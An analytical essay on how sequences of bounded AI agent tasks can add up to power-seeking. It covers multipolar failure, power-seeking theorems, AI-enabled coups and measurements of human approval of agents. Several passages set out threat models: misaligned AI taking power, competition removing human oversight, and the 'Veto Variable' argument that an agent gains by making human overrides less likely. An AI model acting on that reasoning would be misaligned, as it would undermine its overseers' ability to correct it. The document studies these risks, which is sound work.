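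In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a *robust agent-agnostic process* as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. He thinks such processes could be dangerous without being agents. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and anyone can be at the front. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

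Critch's main story is the "production web". Companies adopt AI software that manages staff and recommends business decisions, and firms that automate less fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with each other. Eventually nobody can stop them, and they use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third, banks automate instead of losing out to digital currencies. All three end the same way because the competitive pressure remains. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave input on the idea, commented as tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the actions of particular firms.

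These are thought experiments, and Critch wrote both the variations and their shared ending, so their agreement isn't evidence that competition leads to that ending. Competition also doesn't by itself explain why owners lose their say, though it does explain why firms reinvest so much. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners could presumably ask it to protect the drinking water. The story needs a further step, such as boards that stop meeting with their AI managers because the meetings slow the company down, even though every board would prefer that all of them slowed down together.

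Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a fuller account of how people could lose their say "without any coordinated power-seeking". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought.
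2. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes the dependence. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that delegate.
3. People then have less money and leverage with which to steer. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.
4. Influence lost in one system weakens the others, because companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion.

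They say this drift can happen while every AI system does exactly what its instructions specify, which is the most important point for bounded tasks. Suppose ten wholesalers each buy repricing software because customers leave firms that reprice once a week. Each purchase is a sensible bounded task, and none of the owners needs to want to grow, but the people who used to set prices still lose their influence over prices.

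In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts follow technical and economic trends forward while society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Feedback in them only makes things worse, whereas in history people have organised, fought back and sometimes changed how a technology developed. This is a fair criticism of their emphasis, but it somewhat overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and doubt that it would work. They expect companies to lobby against it, and they argue that using the state to redistribute wealth would leave people dependent on the state. The two sides differ over how strong the resistance would be, and neither measures it.

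### One person, a firm and a market

The two changes from the wholesaler test give different results in the three cases:

| | One owner | Three partners | Competing wholesalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim could change? | The owner's | The partners', combined by some rule | Each firm's own, but nobody's for the market |
| What happens if it changes? | The tasks change | The tasks change if the rule gives that partner's wishes weight | One firm changes course and may lose customers to the rest |
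| What happens after a swap? | A new agent does the same job | A new agent does the same job | A new firm can take the place of one that closes |
| Where could someone intervene? | The owner, or the loan | The partners and their decision rule | Rules or agreements that cover all the firms |

A market passes the swap test more easily than an owner does, so passing the test isn't enough to show that something is an agent. Unlike an owner, a market has no aim that someone could change. Critch draws a similar practical distinction between giving agents better preferences and reducing the competitive pressure on them, and considers both necessary.

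The wholesaler is in two of these situations at once. Almost any owner in a competitive market would eventually order the price map, the better supplier terms and the repricing software, and an owner who refused might not stay in business long. Persuading this owner to be less ambitious would therefore probably not stop those tasks. But many owners in the same market would never order the list of indebted rivals or the offers to buy them.

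## Check whether the goal behind the sequence rewards gaining power

Whether an owner ever asks the agents for a list of indebted rivals depends mostly on how much the owner wants and for how long, and very little on the agents. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### Earn or expand

Suppose the wholesaler has holdings of 100, counting its warehouses, software, contracts and cash together. Each task can either *earn*, which produces 25 units of output for every 100 units of holdings, or *expand*, which produces no output but increases the holdings available to later tasks by 25%. The owner wants as much total output as possible by the time the tasks run out.

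Take the next task, and let r be the number of tasks that come after it. If all of those later tasks earn, the owner is choosing between two totals:

- Earn now: 25 + 25 × r
- Expand now: 31.25 × r

Expanding gives up 25 units today and adds 6.25 to each of the r later tasks, so it increases the total only if 6.25 × r > 25, or equivalently 0.25 × r > 1. With four later tasks the two choices tie, and with five or more the owner should expand. Working backwards from the last task shows that the same rule holds when the owner can also expand during later tasks.

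| Tasks in the sequence | Best plan | Total output | Output if every task earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earn | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | Expand once, then earn five times | 156 | 150 |
| 10 | Expand five times, then earn five times | 381 | 250 |
| 20 | Expand 15 times, then earn five times | 3,553 | 500 |
| 100 | Expand 95 times, then earn five times | About 200 billion | 2,500 |

The last row is useless as a forecast, because a wholesaler would run out of customers long before then. The important figure in that row is the 95. With slower growth, the effect still appears, but only in longer sequences. If expanding added only 5% per task, the rule would be 0.05 × r > 1, and the owner would expand whenever more than 20 tasks were still to come.

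Each of the hundred tasks can be bounded. An agent that cared only about the output of its own task would always earn, because its r is zero. The agent in the model expands because the owner, who is considering the 99 tasks still to come, tells it to. The result also depends on holdings carrying over between tasks. If they fell back to 100 after each task, expanding would waste time however long the sequence was.

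How much the owner wants matters as much as the horizon. An owner who wants 200 units in total can get them from eight earning tasks without expanding. Expanding wouldn't be quicker, because the best plan for seven tasks produces only 195.

The wholesaler's owner is a worse case than any row of the table. In the model, holdings are only a way to get output, so the owner eventually stops expanding and starts to earn. An owner who wants to stay the largest wants the holdings themselves, or at least more of them than anyone else has. That owner has no reason to stop expanding at the end, and earns mainly to pay for the next expansion.

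The first things to establish about a sequence are how many tasks the principal expects to order and how much would be enough. The principal may not be able to answer the second question, which is also informative.

### What the proofs show

Several researchers have tried to prove that goals in general lead to power-seeking. Their results about the horizon match those of the small model, but each proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real owner.

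*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its agent moves through a finite set of states, each with a reward, and always makes the best possible choice. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's. At γ = 0 the agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward and, like an agent with a single task, gains nothing from having more options later.

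The same γ can describe an impatient owner. Suppose the wholesaler's sequence has no end, but the owner values output from each task at only γ times the same output from the task before. Expanding now costs 25 and brings in 6.25 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which equals 6.25 × γ / (1 − γ). That is more than 25 only if γ is above 0.8. An owner who is desperate for cash this week may therefore never expand, however many tasks are available.

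Turner and colleagues reach their main results by counting goals. Suppose the owner can close the firm or keep it open, and an open firm can either stay the same size or grow. There are six ways to assign the scores 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and closing gets the top score in only two of them. Under the other four, an owner who cares about the long run does best by keeping the firm open. They prove a general version, in which reshuffling any set of rewards among the states favours the larger set of options at least as often as the smaller one. They conclude that agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the results to decision-makers that are far from optimal,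 provided that changing their settings can redirect them.

Thorstad replies to this kind of counting by replacing the single shutdown state with a big network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. The same theorem now implies that most goals favour entering the network. Similarly, if closing the wholesaler's firm could lead to any of ten kinds of retirement, ten of the 12 possible outcomes would follow from closing, and closing would be best under five-sixths of the scorings. If we accept this result, adding harmless states is an easy fix for the danger. If we object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same thing, then the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

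Thorstad also points out that we can learn little about any particular agent from facts about reshuffled goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference. This objection is especially strong for the wholesaler, because the accountant can look at what the owner has ordered so far instead of guessing the owner's goal from a list of possible ones.

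Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give their agent a definite goal and ask what it does to parts of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the world into regions. The agent's score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region, and it can carry resources from one region to another. Their argument runs like this:

1. Some actions pay for themselves, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them.
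2. Having extra resources never reduces what the agent can do elsewhere.
3. So if the agent is indifferent to a region, and resources from it would allow a better result than the agent could get without any, every best plan takes something from that region.
4. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose there.

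Step 4 is the useful one for judging an owner. Suppose the owner's old friend runs one of the indebted rivals, and what happens to the friend's shop matters to the owner by at most 10 points. If buying the shop brings the firm 30 points, the owner buys it. If it brings 8, the theorem doesn't guarantee a purchase, and the owner may leave the friend alone. So it helps to ask which of the owner's concerns stand in the way of growth, and how strong they are.

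An agent that cares about something may still interfere with it, though. In a toy example by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the world is made of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s, and it can burn one digit for the energy to turn another from 0 to 1. It burns nearly everything in a region it doesn't care about, but even in a region it does care about, it burns or converts all but at most one 0. Likewise, an owner who is fond of a rival's shop might buy it to make changes they see as improvements.

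The agent in their model also trades or cooperates with others only as long as doing so brings in more than taking would. They acknowledge that real systems can't maximise as their agent does, and that the model deals with competitors only by assuming the agent can predict them. For a firm, whether trading beats taking depends heavily on how much it would lose by taking, which is mostly a matter of law and of how hard the other side fights.

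### Why a contented owner may still expand

The owner who wanted 200 units looked safe, but the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave a reason why even modest people keep acquiring things. He thought that everyone has a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death", and that greed isn't always the cause. A person may be content with moderate power and still be unable to secure it without getting more.

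In the small model, suppose the owner wants 200 units but fears a price war that would cost 100, and so aims for 300. Earning throughout takes 12 tasks to reach that target, while expanding four times and then earning five times produces 305 in nine tasks. An owner who wants the cushion soon now has a reason to expand that didn't exist at 200, even though the owner's tastes haven't changed.

Hobbes added that competition leads to conflict because one competitor gets what he wants by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling the other. If the wholesaler builds a cushion by buying up a rival's suppliers, the remaining rivals have a reason to build cushions of their own. Hobbes wrote that kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

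Hobbes didn't think everybody ends up this way. In the same chapter he writes that a desire for ease, knowledge or the arts of peace inclines people to obey a common power. Obeying one is part of his solution, because people who can rely on someone else's protection have less need to gather power themselves. A wholesaler can safely stay small if a dependable court enforces its contracts and an insurer covers its losses in a bad year.

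When an owner says "we only want to be safe", it helps to ask what the firm wants to be safe from and how much would be enough. A firm can reach the goal of "enough cash for a six-month price war", but "safe from our competitors" has no end point, because competitors react to what the firm does.

### What an owner could use and what an owner will do

People often decline to do things that would serve one of their goals, because an agent usually has several goals and some scruples. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

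How much power an agent seeks also matters. Nearly everyone pursues some money; Thorstad, for example, wants a monthly salary. Few people pursue a great deal of it at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. A prediction of catastrophe depends on many agents going that far, which Thorstad finds unproven.

This is a good objection to the leap from "the owner wants a bigger firm" to "the owner will do anything to get one", since the owner of a regional wholesaler has a family, a reputation and probably a conscience. It is weaker against the more limited worry about sequences, because dividing the work can hide its purpose from the people doing it. Someone who might refuse to help drive a competitor out of business would see no reason to refuse a request for a table of companies with overdue debts. When the owner splits the plan into six errands, only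 the owner sees all of it, and the owner is the person most likely to have already decided it is acceptable.

Thorstad's main evidence about AI is that language models understand morality well enough not to take badly worded goals literally. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer fast, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everybody tumours for research. But answering a question in a conversation is quite different from carrying out a long task. The tumour plan was also easier to recognise as wrong than most steps in a bad sequence would be.

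*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much the usefulness of power lets us predict about an agent whose goals are unknown, except that it has some and pursues them consistently. In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results, including results it can only make more or less likely. If one option allows everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

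Real options are rarely so tidy, because each one opens some doors and closes others. Tarsney proves that there is then no complete ranking of options by power that predicts what an unknown agent will choose. The proof rests on an example that is easy to follow with numbers. Say that ten things could happen to the firm:

- Option A lets the owner rule out any one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely.
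- Option B lets the owner make any one of them three times as likely as each of the others.

An owner who would be happy with anything except bankruptcy prefers A, which rules it out, to B, which carries a one-in-twelve chance of it. An owner who would be happy only if the firm became the largest prefers B, because it gives a 25% chance of that, against about 11% under A. Which option confers more power therefore depends on which owner is choosing.

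Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. It predicts less in a world like the present one, where even the strongest parties can't hope for that much, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out some pleasant things, such as a quiet private life. A regional wholesaler plainly has no good chance of near-absolute power. A government or a company with a long lead in AI might, so the person judging its sequence of tasks should give the thesis more weight.

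### Companies already fit the argument

Most of the usual argument that AI will seek dangerous amounts of power also seems to apply to companies. Companies pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, large ones can do things no individual could, and they gather money, property and political influence. Yet hardly anyone expects companies to end human control of the future. Most people see them as a source of ordinary trouble that courts, regulators and voters more or less contain.

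Companies have had open-ended goals for centuries and have assigned bounded tasks to pursue them. If that combination were enough to cause disaster, it should have done so by now. So either companies are much more dangerous than people think, or the argument that open-ended goals lead to disaster leaves something out.

Companies are plausibly safer than the feared AI systems because employees can refuse to go along, departments have different goals, and large conspiracies leak. But these safeguards come from people and friction, and the company's goal is still open-ended. If AI agents do a firm's work, it is unclear how much of that friction remains.

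### What has held owners back

| Restraint | At a wholesaler with human staff | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The firm answers for its contracts, and a regulator may look at its purchases | The same rules apply, but the firm can prepare many more deals than before |
| Rivals | They cut prices and court the same suppliers | Little change if they have similar agents, much less restraint if they don't |
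| Staff who can refuse | Six people with different jobs, who talk to each other | Six agents that each see one brief |
| Cost of coordination | Wages, meetings, misunderstandings, quarrels between departments | $1,200 and six days |

The law row is probably the firmest, because the owner remains responsible whoever does the work. But enforcement depends on somebody noticing a violation. In many countries merger rules cover only deals above a certain size, so a firm that buys 12 small rivals in two years may attract less attention than one that buys a single big rival. Before AI agents, the work of finding and approaching 12 targets also slowed such a firm down.

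Competition may be the best protection in an ordinary market, as long as everyone can buy agents. If each of the ten wholesalers can map prices overnight, none gains much on the rest. The concern is a market where one firm has much better agents than the others can buy.

Agents weaken the third restraint the most. When the firm had a buyer, a bookkeeper and a lawyer, each knew roughly what the others were doing. The bookkeeper could ask why the firm needed a list of struggling rivals. Any of them could stall, resign or call a journalist. Staff in small firms probably don't often stop something on grounds of conscience, though it's hard to be sure. Their questions still matter, because an owner who expects to have to explain a plan may drop it before proposing it.

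*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a much more alarming version of this argument about governments. Anyone who wants to seize a state has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. If AI systems loyal to one leader do the soldiers' and officials' work, the leader no longer needs their support. These systems would be far more capable than a wholesaler's price-mapping agent, and the use far worse, but in both cases someone who needed other people's consent stops needing it.

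A commenter on that report considered a case where someone tells AI systems to take over a country and the systems hand the power to that person. The commenter thought this would at least be a sign that the systems do what people tell them, but expected such an attempt to make it very easy for misaligned systems (ones with aims their users don't share) to take power for themselves. The person would have to trust the AI during the attempt and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control.

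The same complication arises at a smaller scale. Suppose the wholesaler's owner lets the buyer and the bookkeeper go. Nobody is left who knows the suppliers well enough to notice that the negotiating agent's discounts come with bad delivery terms. By removing the people who could refuse, the owner has also removed the people who could have caught the agents' mistakes. The owner now depends on the agents, and on the company that supplies them, far more than on any one employee before.

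The firm could restore some of the chance of refusal by showing one agent the whole plan. AI developers train their models to turn down certain requests, so the agent might object to parts of it. The firm could also have one employee read all six briefs together. Both measures require someone to see the whole sequence, so an owner who doesn't want objections can keep the briefs separate.

### Ordinary growth and growth that escapes correction

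Almost every firm tries to gain resources, so finding that a sequence of tasks seeks power isn't enough to justify stopping it. It matters more whether other people can still correct the firm afterwards, by stopping it, leaving it or undoing what it did.

One person can have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would defer to anyone's suggestion. Each could get any pizza, so each has complete power over the order without taking power from the others. Once people want different things and won't give way, one person's power to get a result starts to depend on the others being unable to prevent it, so growth begins to overlap with control over other people.

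For a particular arrangement, one can list everybody who is able to say no to the firm and go through the gains one at a time, asking whether each person could still say no afterwards. At the wholesaler the list would have on it the bank, the suppliers, the customers, the rivals, the staff and the courts. The results don't follow the size of the gain:

- *The loan* makes the firm richer and also gives the bank a hold over it, since the bank can set conditions and call in the debt.
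- *Cheaper supplies* leave the suppliers free to walk away when the contract ends. If the contract also forbids them to sell to anybody else, it takes suppliers away from the rivals.
- *The first purchase of a rival*, in a region with ten of them, leaves customers with nine others to turn to. The ninth purchase leaves them with one.
- *Replacing the bookkeeper* saves a single salary, and may remove the only person who sees all the accounts.

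The third case is hard to detect by checking tasks one by one, because the first and ninth purchases can have identical briefs, budgets and deadlines. The ninth brief doesn't mention the other eight purchases, so a reviewer has to count them.

Goals differ in whether they reward gaining power. A company that aims to sell more pumps than last year can succeed even if a rival improves, though the rival may make it harder. If the company aims to stay the largest pump seller, a better rival threatens the goal itself, so stopping the rival from improving, or keeping customers from hearing about it, serves the goal as well as a lower price would. The owner needn't be ruthless for this to matter, because the goal makes weakening a rival count in favour of an option each time a choice comes up.

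One way to check this is to ask the owner what the firm should do if a rival became clearly better for customers. An owner who answers "catch up, or shrink" and one who answers "buy it before anyone notices" could both have ordered the same price map in the first week. The answer is more informative if the accountant can compare it with the list of people who could still say no after the next purchase.

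## Measure how much human approval slows the sequence

The wholesaler's owner can turn down the next task only if the agents stop and wait for an answer. Waiting also limits how fast the firm can grow by ordering tasks. Both the chance to refuse and the limit on growth depend on how long the agents wait compared with how long they work.

### The cost of a wait

Suppose a task runs for t hours, and its result then waits h hours until the owner approves it and starts the next task. Each round takes t + h hours with the wait and t hours without it. Removing the wait therefore speeds the sequence up by a factor of

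(t + h) / t = 1 + h/t

If an agent works from nine to five and its owner reviews the result at nine the next morning, the working time t is 8 hours and the wait h is 16 hours. Removing the wait makes the sequence three times as fast. If a better model does the same task in one hour and the owner still takes 16 hours to answer, removing the wait makes the sequence 17 times as fast.

| Agent's time per task | Tasks in 30 days with the wait | Tasks in 30 days without it | Speed-up |
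|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 720 | 17 |

With the wait for approval in place, an agent that is eight times as fast gets the firm only 12 more tasks a month. Even an agent that finished tasks instantly couldn't get it past 45 a month. So the wait limits the sequence more than any deadline on a single task does. But the owner gains more from dropping the wait each time the agents get faster. Dropping it would have added 60 tasks a month with the old agent, and would add 678 with the faster one.

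Waiting for human approval can change whether gaining power is worthwhile. In the earn-or-expand model, if expanding adds 5% to the firm's holdings, it is worthwhile only when more than 20 tasks remain. An owner who plans one week ahead can fit in about ten one-hour tasks with the wait, so they never expand. Without the wait, the same owner can fit in 168 tasks and spends most of the week expanding.

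Some delays don't come from the owner. If the bank takes three weeks to decide on the loan, the loan task lasts about 512 hours, and waiting 16 more for the owner to read the application adds 3%. The owner can also shorten the wait while keeping human approval. Most of those 16 hours are evening and sleep, so paying colleagues to check results around the clock might cut h to one hour. A one-hour task would then take two hours a round instead of 17.

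To find h, someone has to record when each result was ready and when the next task started. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that estimating speed-up from AI capability requires such a record, including the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking. It recommends sources such as screen recordings or programming tool logs.

### Longer tasks need fewer approvals

Better agents can also take on bigger tasks, so a project needs fewer approvals. With an approval after each task, a 2,000-hour project, about a year's work for one person, needs 2,000 approvals if it is split into one-hour tasks and about 74 if it is split into 27-hour tasks.

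Both task lengths come from METR, whose researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which they expect it to succeed half the time. When METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the 2025 paper. If that continued, the number of approvals a project needs would halve every 3.6 months.

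A horizon measures how hard a task is, so a 27-hour task doesn't keep an agent busy for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If they are five times faster, the project contains 400 hours of agent work, however the owner divides it.

| Length of each task in human time | Approvals | Agent work | Waiting, at 16 hours each | Speed-up from removing the waits |
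|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 17 days | 3.7 years | 81 |
| 27 hours | 74 | 17 days | 49 days | 4 |

An owner with one-hour tasks is unlikely to tolerate the waits for approval, while an owner with 27-hour tasks might. But the second owner gets far fewer chances to stop the sequence, and each approval covers much more work.

The figure of 74 is too low because half the tasks at that length fail, and each failure requires another attempt and another review. If every attempt had an even chance of success, the owner would need about 148 reviews. But the chance varies by task. When METR tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying won't help with the tasks that always fail, so somebody has to split them up or do them by hand.

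An owner who wants fewer failures has to set shorter tasks. In the 2025 paper, the horizon for 80% success was about one-fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. If that ratio still holds, the tasks should be about 5.4 hours long, so there would be 370 of them. One in five would still fail, which raises the number of reviews to about 460 even if retries work.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 74 could be anywhere from 32 to 170.

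Real work is messier than test tasks, which probably matters more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI can handle at 80% success inside two companies with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks that involve running models for users. If the longest tasks that AI can realistically complete half the time take three hours, the 2,000-hour project has about 670 tasks, not counting failed attempts.

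### Tasks side by side, and rules that cover many tasks

So far each task has waited for the one before it. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems aren't a thousand-hour task, because many agents could do them at once. If the project's 2,000 one-hour tasks were similarly independent, the agents could finish them all in the same hour and wait for the owner only once. Somebody would then have to look at 2,000 results, which at five minutes each would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Almost all the waiting would be gone, and the project would be limited by that person's working time instead.

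The record of carry-over tells the owner which tasks can run together, because it lists which later task needs each result. The wholesaler's six tasks fit into three rounds:

1. Price map, supplier contracts, list of rivals in debt.
2. Loan application, repricing software.
3. Purchase offers.

With 8-hour tasks and 16-hour waits, three rounds take 56 hours, compared with 128 hours for six tasks in a row (leaving aside the bank). The owner makes the same number of decisions, but in batches, and only the longest chain of dependent tasks determines how long the agents wait.

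People already work this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who use agents all day, often in several sessions at once. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a further stage, in which a coordinating program turns a backlog or schedule into continuous work and a person steps in only when something fails.

A standing mandate, which covers many tasks with one decision, goes further still. If one approval covers k tasks in a row, removing the wait speeds the sequence up by only

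1 + h / (k × t)

If the owner's mandate runs for 30 days and the agents do one-hour tasks back to back, k is 720, and removing the approval would save about 2% of the time. If the owner renews the mandate a day before it expires, the agents never wait. The owner would then gain almost no speed by removing the person, but the person also hardly slows the sequence, and 720 tasks can pass between one decision and the next. Anyone judging an arrangement therefore needs to know both the delay per approval and the work per approval, because either number can look harmless without the other.

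### How often people stop their agents

The most detailed data on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions from two sources. Developers who build on Anthropic's models supplied about a million individual actions from thousands of customers, but the researchers could not join these into whole sessions. Claude Code supplied complete sessions, but nearly all of them were programming. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

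A *turn* in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns, those beyond the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shrank somewhat while many new users were joining. The growth was smooth across model releases, so it probably reflects users' trust and ambition as well as what the models could do.

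The formula explains why these users might prefer to skip approvals. A five-minute wait for approval makes a 45-second turn take nearly eight times as long, but adds only 11% to a 45-minute turn.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

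Anthropic's researchers conclude that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though they also mention more ordinary explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have found the setting that changes this, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder things. The two kinds of control also protect against different mistakes. Approval makes the agent wait for the person, while relying on interruption avoids that delay but works only if the person notices a mistake soon enough. An owner can interrupt a price map halfway through without losing much, but interrupting a contract is useless once the supplier has signed it.

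Only 0.8% of the actions in the developers' data appeared to be irreversible, like that contract. If the owner approved only those, the agents would rarely wait, and only where approval matters most. Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, saying they create friction without necessarily improving safety. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it for actions that people can undo.

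None of this measures re-authorization. Someone who switches off every approval prompt still types the next request, and a median turn of 45 seconds means most users were present. Later figures point to heavier use. In a study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In a November follow-up to its September post, OpenAI reported that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents finished unaided had doubled since March, from 23% to 46%.

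### Whether competition removes the person

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks the trend has an obvious end. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was answering the proposal that AI should only give advice, which people then check and carry out. The economic half of the reply goes like this:

1. Speeding up one step of a process helps only as much as that step's share of the total time (*Amdahl's law*).
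2. If the person who oversees a trading program accounts for half the delay, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast, however good the program gets.
3. As the AI improves, the person's share of the delay grows, and so does the gain from removing the person. Eventually it may pay to use an AI that is worse in other respects.
4. Firms and armies that remove the person outcompete those that don't.

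Step 2 is the formula above with h equal to t. Gwern adds that people can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made mistakes, even ones as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely make decisions also get worse at making them. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

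Drexler disagreed. He argued that human oversight needn't slow down even very fast AI-driven research, because people can guide and monitor the work from outside the fast loop without taking part in it. He also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, because speed matters most for tactical choices, such as which order to place in a given second. For strategic choices, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can plan can also offer a person several plans to choose from.

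Applying the formula to one decision at a time resolves most of this disagreement. If rivals change their prices every few minutes, an owner who approves each price change by hand will lose sales, and Gwern is right that this person won't last. But the decision whether to keep buying rivals comes up perhaps once a quarter. Even if the owner takes a week to decide and all the agents sit idle, removing the owner would speed the firm up by only 8%. If the agents do other work during that week, the gain is close to zero. A wholesaler can therefore stay competitive by letting software set prices within limits the owner chooses.

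Two parts of Gwern's argument still hold. First, the work between strategic decisions may not keep taking a quarter. If agents come to do three months of work in three days, a week of thought makes the firm more than three times slower, and the strategic decision has effectively become a tactical one. Second, the chess example doesn't depend on delay. If an AI chose acquisitions clearly better than the owner does, the owner would lose money by choosing, even if the choice took no time.

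On that second point, the evidence so far favours Drexler. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models do much better where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's September post likewise describes people setting research priorities, judging which results to pursue and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Those are strategic decisions, and OpenAI has about as much reason to hurry as any company. But OpenAI is describing itself, and judgment may just be the last of the models' abilities to improve.

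Drexler's point about oversight is also limited to basic research. He treated applications that act on the world as raising different concerns. Somebody who monitors a research program from outside can discard a bad result the next day. Most of the wholesaler's results can be discarded in the same way, but its contracts and purchases can't, so a person has to approve those before they go ahead, even though this causes delays.

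### Whether an override costs the owner something

Approvals take time, but an owner might also dislike them because somebody could say no. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that this possibility is a disadvantage for a capable AI agent whatever its goal is. As long as people can revoke the goal, there is some chance that they will, which lowers how much of it the agent can expect to achieve. If there is a 10% chance of an override that would destroy half of what the agent is after, the expected loss is 5%. The agent would then gain from making an override less likely, as long as doing so sacrificed less of the goal than it saved, which is at most 5%.

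The argument needs three conditions:

- The agent treats its goal as settled.
- Achieving the goal doesn't itself depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto.
- The agent gives the override no credit for correcting anything, either the goal or its own mistakes in pursuing it.

Clark accepts that people disagree about how often AI systems meet these conditions. An agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer to keep the human veto, because a refusal gives it information about that goal.

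For the wholesaler, the argument's conclusion depends on who holds the veto. Clark's third condition fails when the owner checks the agents' work, because the check is meant to catch mistakes. Suppose each wait costs the firm $100 in lost time, and one task in 20 contains a mistake that would cost $10,000. The average task then carries $500 of avoidable loss, so the check pays if the owner catches at least a fifth of the mistakes. If the agents' errors fall to one task in 200, the average loss is $50, and even a perfect check no longer pays. An owner can therefore come to meet the third condition gradually and for good reasons. The approval then serves only to decide whether the sequence should go on, which an owner with a settled goal considers already decided.

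Vetoes that other people hold over the owner fit the argument much better. When a regulator blocks the next purchase, a partner votes against expansion, or a bank refuses to lend for it, the owner doesn't see the refusal as correcting an error about whether the firm should be the largest. Each refusal lowers the owner's chance of success, so the owner has some reason to make such refusals less likely. Clark lists removal, compliance, indispensability and influence as ways to do this, and says the choice depends on the resources each requires. The owner could keep each purchase too small for a merger review, become a customer too important for the bank to lose, buy the partner out, or obey the regulator, which often takes the fewest resources.

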